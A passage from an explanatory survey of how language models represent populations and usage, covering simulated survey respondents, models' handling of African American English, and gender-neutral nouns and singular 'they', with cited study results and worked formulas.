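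Historians may be able to use a language model's probabilities instead of a chatbot's answers. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring the probability a model gives it in different years, countries and genres. With an accurate enough model, this could show when a rule of behaviour spread and where writers ignored it. Historians could study a prejudiced statement the same way, without prompting a model to state it as an opinion.

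## Simulated survey respondents

Researchers also use language models to simulate living people. Many social scientists have adopted this method, called silicon sampling, since 2023. They give a language model a person's age, education, political party and other traits, ask it to answer a questionnaire as that person would, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of people.

Simulated respondents appeal to researchers mainly because they cost less than real ones. Researchers use them to test a questionnaire before paying for interviews, to fill in groups with few real respondents, and sometimes to replace a survey. For these purposes, a model has to express views that its developers wouldn't endorse. For example, a health agency can't learn how people who distrust vaccines would react to a leaflet if all its simulated respondents trust vaccines.

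### What has to match

A simulation can match a population's average opinion and still misrepresent everyone in it. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three imaginary models. The table adapts that illustration to a yes-or-no question and three equal-sized groups, with invented figures for the share of each that answers "yes".

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average |
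|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Model that ignores groups | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model that exaggerates | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Model that mixes up A and B | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

All three models reproduce the average answer perfectly, but the spread of answers matters too. On a five-point scale, a group in which everyone picks the middle option has the same average as a group split evenly between the two ends, even though only the second group is divided.

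### Emulation and estimation

Earlier studies disagreed about how well language models simulate opinion. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these studies had mixed up two tasks. In emulation, the model answers as one person, many times over, and the researchers count the answers. In estimation, the model directly states the percentage of people who would give each answer. A post-trained model might be good at estimation but bad at emulation, and most of the discouraging studies had tested post-trained models on emulation.

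The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of three models: one from the Qwen3 family, with 14 billion parameters, and two from Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion. They used 59 questions, each with four possible answers, from a survey on economic inequality that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran in September 2019. They tested each model separately for seven groups: Americans in general, Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes.

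For emulation, each model answered every question 100 times in its own words, without seeing the options. The base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had already said, for example, "I am a Democrat." The post-trained models were told to answer as a person with that attribute. Another language model then matched each answer to one of Pew's options, and a researcher who checked 200 of the matches agreed with 74% of them. For estimation, the models saw the options and gave a percentage for each.

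Grief-Albert and colleagues measured error in two ways. Let H_i be the share of real people who choose option i, and M_i the share in the model's answers. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

TVD = ½ Σ |H_i − M_i|

This is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the real ones. It runs from 0 to 1 and treats all wrong options alike. Wasserstein distance also counts how many places along the scale each answer would have to move. To compute it, one compares running totals, for every option except the last:

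W = Σ |(H_1 + … + H_i) − (M_1 + … + M_i)|

Suppose a question asks how big a problem something is, with options from "very big" to "not a problem". The figures in this table are invented.

| | Very big | Fairly big | Small | Not a problem | TVD | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Model 1 | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
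| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Always "very big" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Models 1 and 2 each misplace a tenth of their answers, Model 1 by one step and Model 2 by three. The model in the last row always gives the most popular answer. By both measures, it does worse than a blind guess of 25% for each option.

### What post-training changed

The next table gives the average errors in the experiment. Lower is better.

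| Model | Emulation, TVD | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, TVD | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
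| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Equal shares | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The base models were better emulators in every pair and condition. The post-trained models were generally better estimators, though the smallest pair was nearly tied. In the largest pair, the post-trained model's TVD was lower than the base model's for estimation (0.185 against 0.223) but much higher for emulation (0.427 against 0.274).

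Although the base models emulated respondents better than the post-trained models did, they beat equal shares in only 11 of 21 comparisons by TVD. By Wasserstein distance they beat equal shares in 20 of 21, which suggests that their misplaced answers were usually close to the right ones. A researcher who only wants percentages would do better to ask the larger post-trained Olmo model to estimate them, since its estimates were closer to Pew's results than any the base models produced by emulation.

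Post-trained Qwen had the most trouble emulating very conservative Americans, though it could describe their views fairly well. Its TVD was 0.597 when it answered as them, but only 0.258 when it estimated their answers.

The post-trained models also repeated themselves. Pairs of their answers to the same question had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in two-word phrases as pairs of the base models' answers, even though the researchers had raised the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

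### Groups that move too close or too far apart

To test whether the models preserved differences between groups, Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the TVD between each pair of the six groups, both in Pew's data and in the emulated answers. On average, the groups were about 70% as far apart in the base models' answers as in Pew's data, and about twice as far apart in the post-trained models' answers.

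The 70% figure may make the base models look better than they should. Even two batches of 100 answers from the same group would differ by chance (by about 0.1 if the four options were equally popular). This noise makes groups look further apart than they are.

Grief-Albert and colleagues consider the doubling consistent with stereotyped characters. Always repeating each group's majority answer could also cause much of it on its own. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats agree with a statement, a distance of 0.2. Every simulated Republican would then agree and every simulated Democrat would disagree, so the distance would grow to 1. But if the real shares were 60% and 80%, all the simulated respondents would agree, and the distance would shrink to 0.

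This could explain why other researchers have found the opposite error. Da Silva and colleagues tested mostly post-trained models on four questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. In 43 of 52 tests, the models portrayed demographic groups as more alike than they were. They exaggerated differences only on religious attendance and trust in other people. So post-trained models don't always caricature groups, but they may be especially likely to on US economic policy, because the parties often take opposite sides.

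### Why the answers narrow

Grief-Albert and colleagues offer one explanation based on the persona selection model, a theory that post-training selects one character, a helpful assistant, from the many that a base model can imitate. A post-trained model asked to speak as a Republican may therefore be producing an assistant's impression of a Republican. The theory would also explain why estimation improves, since a helpful assistant answers factual questions as well as it can. A simpler explanation is that post-training makes all output less varied without selecting a character, and the experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

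Other evidence links the narrowing to post-training. Jang and colleagues computed how post-training had changed a small Qwen model's parameters, then applied different amounts of that change to the base model. They asked each version to choose among options in stated proportions. The total variation distance (TVD) between the model's choices and those proportions was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it.

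Training data affects when a model's answers become less diverse. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed several versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through post-training. At each stage they generated 16 answers per prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

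| Version | Training on example answers | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from reasoning written by only two other models, which may be why it lost so much diversity at the first stage. It lost even more, 78%, on PRISM, a set of prompts that tests whether models impose one perspective on contested topics. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost its diversity more gradually, but ended up with about as little. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and kept nearly all of its diversity. It was also no better than the base model at writing stories, so the other versions may have had to lose some diversity to give better answers.

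In a survey of opinions, unpopular answers are part of the result, so less variety can't be defended as fewer mistakes, as it sometimes can on a mathematics problem.

### Knowing a view and voicing it

Jang and colleagues found the same gap between estimation and emulation in GPT-4o, using 100 other Pew questions. The model's total variation distance (TVD) from the real results was 0.46 when it played 100 different people and 0.22 when it stated the distribution in one answer. Choosing the 100 people to match Pew's actual respondents didn't help. In a test repeated 50 times, 57% of person-question pairs produced the same answer every time.

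The researchers also checked whether emulation failed because GPT-4o lacked information about some questions. The errors in its estimates and in its emulated answers were almost uncorrelated across questions, and even on the 25 questions where its estimates were worst, they were more accurate than its emulated answers. Post-training can thus leave a model's information about a population's views intact while making it worse at answering as that population would. The evidence that post-training is responsible comes from smaller models, because nobody outside OpenAI can test GPT-4o's base model.

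The main experiment also couldn't include the most capable systems, because companies don't release the base models behind them. The trade-off may be larger, smaller or absent in those systems. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only economic questions, on which Americans' views follow party lines unusually closely. Their Pew data dates from 2019, while the models learned from text that runs to 2024 or 2025, so some of the errors may reflect real changes in opinion.

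The gap may also come from the prompts, since one kind of model continued an interview and the other followed an instruction. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description, GPT-4o's emulation error fell from 0.46 to 0.36, and the differences between its simulated Democrats and Republicans became more realistic. Varying the prompts therefore recovered some of the lost variety, but it was still far less accurate than asking the model for the percentages.

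### Good averages and missing people

Researchers who use post-trained models for emulation anyway may not notice the errors. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 imitate each of 2,012 people who had answered the World Values Survey in Singapore 30 times. The survey included questions about how justifiable various acts are, rated from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). The model's averages were moderately accurate, but some opinions disappeared.

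| Act | Real average | Simulated average, one question or block at a time | Simulated average, all questions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man beating his wife | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Terrorism | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Political violence | 1.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 4.20 |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 6.24 |

The real average of 1.30 in the first row means that at least one respondent in thirty, and perhaps many more, did not answer "never". Some of them may have misunderstood the question. The simulated average is off by only 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, yet a researcher who wants to know who tolerates domestic violence would find nobody to study in the simulated sample.

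The simulated Singaporeans were also more tolerant of divorce and homosexuality than the real ones, and more favourable to immigration. On whether immigrants fill important jobs, they averaged 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2, while real people averaged 1.24. The study has no base model for comparison, so it can't show whether the developers' values caused the differences. Most people probably answer "never" about terrorism, so a model that always gave the most common answer would produce the same 1.00.

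Errors don't always favour the approved opinion. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three models to predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines. Of the respondents, 4% disagreed that vaccines are safe. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that none would, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated scepticism, predicting that 34% would. Gemini 3 Flash got the average almost exactly right, but it put 63% of people in a single category and only 1% in the neutral one, which 26% had chosen. All three models made larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats, and the gap was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

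Huang and Lee also found that a prompt can improve one kind of accuracy while worsening another. On the second question, about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, a more formal prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions match individual answers more closely on one common measure, but moved their overall distribution further from the real one.

Simulated people can be unrealistic even if the answers to each question have the right distribution. Suppose half of a population answers "yes" to two questions and the other half answers "no" to both. A simulation in which half the people say "yes" only to the first question and half only to the second would match both totals without containing a single real type of person. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tests six models for this problem. It measures how far real people are from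 the most similar simulated person, relative to their distance from the most similar other real person, and focuses on the people who are hardest to match. A score of 1 means that the simulation represents people as well as another human sample would.

On the World Values Survey's US data, the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. A program that drew each answer separately from the real distribution, ignoring how a person's answers fit together, scored 1.16. That program had the advantage of using the real results, but when the researchers corrected the models' answers to match the same results question by question, the scores only fell to between 1.13 and 1.15. A statistical model that also accounted for how answers to different questions go together reached 1.04.

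A model can also do well overall but poorly for one group. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 74 people from a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation and used it to simulate the rest. They scored how well it reproduced the links between people's traits and their ability to tell true claims from false ones. The score was 0.85 for everyone and 0.40 for conservatives. The sample included only 215 conservatives, so the second figure is very uncertain.

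da Silva and colleagues found a similar contrast for much narrower groups, which they defined by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. On scales where 1 is perfect, the typical simulation scored 0.83 for accuracy within groups but 0.06 for reproducing which groups resembled each other. In 157 of 164 tests, a program that ignored demographics and gave every group the overall average was at least as accurate as the model. With groups this narrow, chance differences among the real respondents probably kept any model from scoring close to 1 on resemblance. Still, 0.06 is close to nothing.

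### What an estimate is worth

Newer models estimate opinion better, but they don't replace a survey. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's accuracy by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate on average. Across 961 questions from older surveys, Claude Fable 5.2 matched a sample of 23 people and GPT-6 Astra a sample of 21. On a question that splits the public 60/40, a sample of 23 people is typically off by about ten percentage points.

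Models may remember some published results. On questions from one much-cited US survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people, far more than on any other survey. Bang and colleagues therefore also used 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training ended, mostly in the United States and western Europe. The best model was worth 49 people on these. On survey collections covering populations that write less of the web, including those in Africa and Latin America, the best model was worth only 13 to 17 people. Combining all sixteen models in the study hardly helped because they made similar mistakes.

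Real data helped much more. The strongest model's estimate for a US demographic or political group was about as accurate as polling 27 members of that group. When the researchers first gave the model the poll's overall result, that figure rose to 163. The overall result by itself was only as accurate as polling 15 members. Apparently the model could estimate fairly well how each group differs from the country as a whole, even when its estimate for the country was wrong. A polling company could therefore interview fewer people from small groups, provided it still interviews enough people to get the overall result right.

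None of this helps a researcher who needs words instead of percentages, such as how a vaccine sceptic might object to a leaflet. Grief-Albert and colleagues recommend using base models for this, after checking them against real data. Jang and colleagues suggest that developers could instead change post-training to score how well a group of answers matches a population, rather than only rewarding the best single answer. They haven't tested this, but it would let a developer keep one careful default answer for ordinary users and still train the model to give a realistic range when someone asks for a population.

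## African American English: when correction is the complaint

In the cases so far, people worried about harm to a group mostly wanted developers to correct a model's usage, and people who wanted an accurate model of language resisted. With African American English, critics object to the correction itself. They want models to represent the dialect more accurately and to stop turning it into standard English.

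### A dialect with its own grammar

Many African Americans, and some people from other groups, speak African American English, which researchers also call African American Vernacular English or African American Language. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) puts the number of speakers at more than 30 million.

The dialect has rules, and some of them express distinctions that standard English verbs don't. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) explains that the "be" in "She be working late" means that she does so regularly. Without "be", "She working late" usually means that she is doing it now. A program that changes the first sentence to "She is working late" therefore changes its meaning as well as its style. Another rule is negative concord, in which several negative words express a single negation, as they can in Spanish. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American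 Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) gives the example "I don't never have no problems".

A language ideology is a belief about which language is correct, natural or proper, and it often reflects attitudes towards the people who speak that language. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) discusses what the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green called the "myth of the standard language", the belief that one variety is inherently better than the rest. Many linguists reject this belief. Standard English owes its position to political and economic power, and breaking a rule of standard grammar doesn't make a sentence in another dialect wrong, as Pullum argued about the verb ending *-s*.

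Such beliefs can also distort claims about usage. In 2024, commentators blamed Nigerian English for ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve". Ugwuanyi checked a large news corpus and found that "delve into" was most common in several Asian varieties of English, and that Nigerian English was not among the leaders.

### What the training text contains

A model has little chance to learn African American English from its corpus. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to look for the dialect in 12 public corpora. It labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as African American English, and even fewer in a corpus of educational pages. Comparing these figures with the Black share of the US population, about 13.6%, exaggerates the shortage, because people use the dialect mainly in speech, many of its speakers write standard English online, and much English web text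 comes from other countries.

Filtering adds to the shortage. By Deas and colleagues' counts, C4's list of "bad" words removed about 37% of the documents labelled as African American English, but only about 8% of all documents.

The text that remains is often a poor sample of how people talk. Three native speakers checked some C4 documents and found features of the dialect in only 23% of those the classifier was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The examples that looked genuine included rap lyrics and posts in which companies imitated the dialect. The checkers judged more than a quarter of the dialect texts unsuitable for a model to imitate, although they rarely agreed on which ones. A model could match this corpus perfectly and still represent the dialect badly, which is the kind of representation bias that Bender and colleagues warned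 about.

### The preference for standard English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) tests whether models continue in the dialect when given text written in it. The researchers took 17,479 tweets in African American English and used a Gemini model to translate each into standard English. They split both versions of each tweet in two and measured the probability that six post-trained models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, assigned to each ending after each opening. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six assigned a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room".

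Their main score adds up the preference for standard English after both kinds of opening. If P(a | b) is the probability of an ending in variety a after an opening in variety b, the score for one tweet is

[ln P(standard | standard) − ln P(dialect | standard)] + [ln P(standard | dialect) − ln P(dialect | dialect)]

A model that favoured the matching variety equally strongly in both cases would score zero. If the first bracket were 40 and the second 20, the model would score 60. Its preference for standard English would halve after a dialect opening, which shows some adaptation to the dialect, but it would still favour standard English.

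The six models' average scores ranged from 35 to 89, and for all six the standard endings were more predictable, even after dialect openings. The researchers sorted the tweets by grammatical feature to see which ones triggered this preference. In every model, it was strongest for features of sentence structure, especially negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". It was also fairly strong for markers before the verb, such as "done" in "she done finished", and weaker for habitual "be" and non-standard auxiliaries, such as "we was".

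The results were less uniform when the researchers asked the models to choose between the two endings. After dialect openings, four models usually chose standard English, DeepSeek-R1 chose each about half the time, and Gemma-3 chose the dialect 63.4% of the time. This test is sensitive to where the sentences are cut, and a different cut raised Phi-4's choice of dialect endings from 40.1% to 60.1%. The researchers attribute the rise to mismatched endings that repeated or omitted words at the join. They rely more on the probability score, which barely changed.

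The probability score may exaggerate the preference, however, because people spell the dialect in many ways. Suppose 60% of people who start in the dialect also finish in it, split evenly among three spellings, and the other 40% finish in standard English, which has one spelling. A perfectly accurate model would give each dialect version 20% and the standard version 40%, and the score would count this as a preference for standard English. The standard versions also came from a language model, and other models may predict such prose more easily than tweets. The scores are large enough that the preference is probably real, but they don't show how much of it is a failure to describe usage.

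The researchers then tried to reduce the preference by steering, as Li and colleagues had done with toxicity. They derived a "dialect direction" from 7,000 tweets and their translations and applied it in four layers of each network. The table shows the results on 2,000 other tweets.

| Model | Preference score before | Preference score after | Dialect ending chosen before | Dialect ending chosen after |
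|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 60.6 | 48.2 | 39.3% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 70.8 | 60.3 | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mistral | 57.3 | 49.7 | 29.5% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.9 | 60.8 | 43.8% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 89.3 | 82.9 | 42.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 34.9 | 27.6 | 41.3% | 65.4% |

On dialect openings, steering changed the models' choices by 18 to 24 points but reduced the preference score by only 7% to 21%, so most of the measured preference remained. It had little effect on how the models continued standard English, except that Phi-3 became noticeably worse at predicting standard text. Three native speakers on the research team compared steered and original continuations of 200 dialect openings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the original in 9.8%. They flagged 35.2% of the original continuations as exaggerated,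 compared with 5.1% of the steered ones.

### How post-training could pass the preference on

Because the researchers tested only post-trained models, their results don't show whether the preference came from the corpus or from later training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. The study used a set of rules to translate 1,843 prompts, along with a better and a worse answer to each, into African American English. All 17 reward models tested were less accurate at picking the better answer after translation. Accuracy fell by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

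All 17 also gave higher scores to answers in standard English than to the same answers in the dialect, even when the prompt was in the dialect. A model would therefore score higher by switching to standard English than by matching the prompt.

Mire and colleagues got mixed results with 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written, mostly tweets. Six reward models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the dialect versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. These texts had no prompts, which is unusual for reward model input. But the translation rules also produce odd text. In earlier tests, speakers rated the naturalness of the respelled words at about 3 out of 5. Some reward models may be penalising awkward spelling more than the dialect itself.

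As with the nurse's pronouns, a small difference in reward would change how a model replies. Suppose a base model uses African American English in 20% of its replies to messages written in that dialect. If raters prefer the standard version of a reply 55% of the time, and β is again 0.1, the share of dialect replies falls to about 3%. This can happen even if the raters don't dislike the dialect. Ugwuanyi notes that developers typically tell raters to put correctness and consistency first, which could have the same effect. Mire and colleagues didn't train a model with any of these reward models, so we don't know how much of the preference would carry over.

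### What models write when they try

Dunlap and McCoy compared three models' use of the dialect with speakers' use of it in transcripts of 272 interviews and about 110,000 tweets from 2013. They told the models to talk about their lives as an African American man or woman from a particular city, and separately to write tweets in the dialect. They counted seven grammatical features. The table shows how often three of them appeared per 10,000 sentences.

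| Setting | Feature | Speakers | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Habitual "be" | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Interviews | "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |
| Interviews | Negative concord | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Tweets | Habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Tweets | "Ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Tweets | Negative concord | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |

Dunlap and McCoy conclude that the models usually underuse the dialect's features, but they sometimes overuse them. In tweets, Llama 3 used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did, and habitual "be" about a tenth as often. The models also tended to use the features with different subjects than people did. The interview figures are harder to interpret because the prompt described an African American speaker without asking for the dialect, which may be why GPT-4o mini avoided "ain't".

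The content of the models' interviews was a problem too. In the sample that Dunlap and McCoy read, the models often described absent fathers, gangs, and basketball or the army as a way out. Other passages expressed pride in Black history. GPT-4o mini's interviews were also clearly more cheerful than the real ones.

Other speakers have judged models' dialect more favourably. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 228 Black Americans to rate passages without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants rated the presence of dialect features at 0.18 in real interview answers and 1.18 in GPT-4o mini's continuations. On average, they judged the models' text neither mocking nor offensive, except for Llama 3's continuations of tweets, which they considered slightly mocking (0.14, compared with −0.79 for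 the real tweets).

The two studies are compatible. Sandoval and colleagues gave the models real examples of the dialect, because without them the models often refused or went off topic. Their raters also judged an overall impression, which a model can create through spelling while getting the grammar wrong. One Mixtral passage that a rater found strongly mocking included the words "ah wuz livin' in dat kinda environment". Sounding more like the dialect than its speakers do is a sign of exaggeration, so GPT-4o mini's higher ratings aren't simply a success.

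### What speakers want

Sandoval and colleagues also surveyed 104 Black Americans about when a model should use the dialect. For settings such as customer service, a personal assistant and an online course, respondents could choose standard English only, the dialect only, automatic detection, a switch the user controls, or no preference. Most chose standard English or the switch, and standard English was especially popular for completing emails. Respondents were more open to the dialect in informal settings, and to automatic detection in text messages. They were volunteers from an online research site, and most had attended college, so other speakers may feel differently.

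Finch and colleagues' results also support a standard default for text. Twelve students who regularly used the dialect rated chatbots' side of 100 prepared conversations, and the standard version scored best on every measure, including trustworthiness. Scores tended to fall as the dialect got stronger. Eight students rated spoken versions, and an African American voice speaking standard English scored best overall. With a little dialect added, that voice still seemed warmer than a standard voice. The heaviest dialect did badly in both tests, perhaps because the models produced it mainly by respelling words. Both groups were small, came from one university, and watched conversations instead of taking part.

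People can also want conflicting things from the same tool. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Many valued help with sounding professional. One called ChatGPT's continuation of her story "almost disrespectful" and compared its language to films from the 1970s. But she also suggested that AI should perhaps use African American English if it could avoid stereotypes. Two others thought output in the dialect would make the technology more inclusive.

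### Caricature, appropriation and a shared standard

The complaint about 1970s films concerns caricature, which better training could in principle fix. Similar faults appear with other varieties. Ugwuanyi describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was asked to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. It exaggerated the variety's features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language.

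Imitating the dialect accurately wouldn't answer the objection about appropriation. Dunlap and McCoy point to concerns that companies build products from the work of Black artists and other writers without credit or payment, and a company could do this with an accurate imitation too. Some of the people Basoah and colleagues interviewed felt that the dialect should stay within their community. A chatbot isn't a member of that community, which is also why it can't reclaim a slur. This is a good reason not to use the dialect by default, but a weaker reason to refuse a speaker who asks for it. Sandoval and colleagues think the benefits of offering it outweigh the risks.

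There is also a reasonable case for standard English in formal writing. Readers of a contract or a medical leaflet may come from anywhere, and a shared written form means they don't all have to learn each other's dialects. Someone who asks for help with a job application also wants it to succeed. Both arguments depend only on many readers knowing or expecting standard English, not on it being better.

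Some of that expectation is prejudice. Sandoval and colleagues note that Black Americans have good reason to avoid the dialect outside personal settings, because employers and schools have discriminated against people who use it. Their respondents' preference for standard English in emails may partly reflect this discrimination, and a tool that always supplies standard English does nothing to change what employers expect. But a developer who ignored the preference to challenge employers would expose the applicant to that same discrimination.

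### Understanding, preserving and imitating

A model can understand a dialect without writing it, and whether it should understand the dialect is much less contested than whether it should write it. In the July 2026 study, the six models labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. For each model, the researchers kept only tweets that got the same label in the original and after translation into standard English and back. Gemma-3 gave the standard English version of these tweets a different label in 13% of cases, and Llama 3.1 did so in 48%. Llama 3.1 also often changed its label between two dialect versions of the same tweet, so some of its errors come from general inconsistency.

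Misunderstanding can also affect safety. Mire and colleagues used a reward model to compare answers to "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", and it correctly preferred a refusal. When the prompt and the answers were in African American English ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"), it preferred an answer that gave out a PIN.

A model may understand what someone writes in African American English and still judge the writer negatively because of the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises a study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. For example, the models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of the dialect. Accurate recognition of the dialect is part of this problem, so developers have to stop the model from using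 it to draw conclusions about the person.

Preserving a user's wording is easier for a program than imitating it. Several people told Basoah and colleagues that autocorrect kept replacing words they had chosen, and one expected it to change "fleek", from a slang phrase for "perfect", to "flake". A spelling checker can leave such words alone without producing any dialect. Like a dictionary, it could also label a phrase as non-standard without changing it, which would help someone writing to an employer. Labels on every message to a friend would be another form of correction, so users need to be able to turn them off.

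Autocomplete is harder because it has to add words in the user's voice. If it always adds standard English, it changes how the user sounds, but if it uses the dialect, it may make mistakes. The survey by Sandoval and colleagues suggests that the same person may want "Imma" in a text message and "I'm going to" in an email, so a program can't choose between them just by detecting that someone speaks the dialect.

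## Gender-neutral nouns and singular "they"

An autocomplete program can copy its user's dialect, but it has no settled usage to copy when people disagree about a change in wording, as English speakers do about gender-neutral language. Some write "congressperson" where others write "congressman" or "congresswoman", and some use "they" for one named person, as in "Hayden left their computer on". Linguists call deliberate changes of this kind gendered language reform.

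Suppose a user asks for a short profile of a politician called Casey and doesn't mention gender. A model could choose its nouns and pronouns in at least four ways. If it followed past frequency, which a corpus full of older text reflects, it would probably write "congressman" and "he". Current frequency might favour other words, but a developer would have to measure it in recent text. A style guide gives a rule, though publishers' guides may contradict each other. Casey may also have a preference that differs from all of these. Past and current frequency are descriptive targets, and a style guide is a normative one. Casey's preference is partly both, because it is a fact about Casey but becomes a reason to use a particular pronoun only through a norm of courtesy.

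### Two reforms at different stages

Neutral job titles are an older reform than "they" for a named individual, and much more widely accepted. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2024) explains that feminists promoted these titles to include women, and that later campaigners also wanted to include nonbinary people. Some neutral titles, such as "firefighter", are now so ordinary that few readers notice them. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (Bartl, Murphy and Leavy, 2025) cites research in which models had less trouble with "they" for an unknown person, as in "someone left their umbrella", than for a named individual.

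Watson and colleagues used the two reforms to study which beliefs about good language a model's word choices reflect. They tested three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families, three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three of Meta's Llama models. For nouns, they compiled 52 sets of a neutral, a feminine and a masculine form to complete sentences such as "Casey is a …". For pronouns, they took 40 sentences from an earlier experiment with people. They filled both kinds of sentence with 40 names, including 20 neutral ones, like Hayden, ten feminine and ten masculine. The GPT models saw only 12 of the noun sets, because OpenAI stopped giving researchers access to the probabilities before the larger test. On those 12 sets, the other models gave much the same results as on all 52.

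The measure is the share of probability that goes to the neutral form, out of the forms under comparison:

share = P(neutral) / [P(neutral) + P(feminine) + P(masculine)]

Suppose that after "Casey is a", a model gives "congressperson" a probability of 0.002, "congresswoman" 0.003 and "congressman" 0.005. The neutral share is 0.002/0.010, or 20%. The formula ignores the other 99% of the probability, which goes to continuations such as "teacher", so common and rare jobs count equally.

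### When "correct" resembles "conservative"

In their first experiment, Watson and colleagues asked the model for the best word to complete each sentence, and put an instruction before the request. In seven of the instructions, they asked for language with a positive quality, such as "correct" or "natural". In others, they told the model to sound progressive, liberal or conservative. A third group described positions that people associate with one political side, such as wanting to avoid misgendering anyone (referring to them as the wrong gender) or to avoid "overly PC language".

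The researchers then checked which political instruction gave results closer to those for the positive qualities. If the share for "they" were 10% under "correct", 6% under "conservative" and 40% under "progressive", the conservative result would be 4 points away and the progressive result 30, so the researchers would count this as a conservative bias.

For pronouns, the results for the positive qualities mostly resembled those for the conservative instructions. This test excluded two Flan-T5 models because they didn't use "they" more when told to be progressive. For nouns, the results were closer to "progressive" in some models and to "conservative" in others. Watson and colleagues suggest that neutral nouns are now established enough to seem correct to people of any politics. When they used the positions instead of the political labels, the results for the positive qualities were closer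 to the conservative side in almost every case, for both nouns and pronouns. This was largely because an instruction to be inclusive increased the share of neutral forms more than the word "progressive" did.

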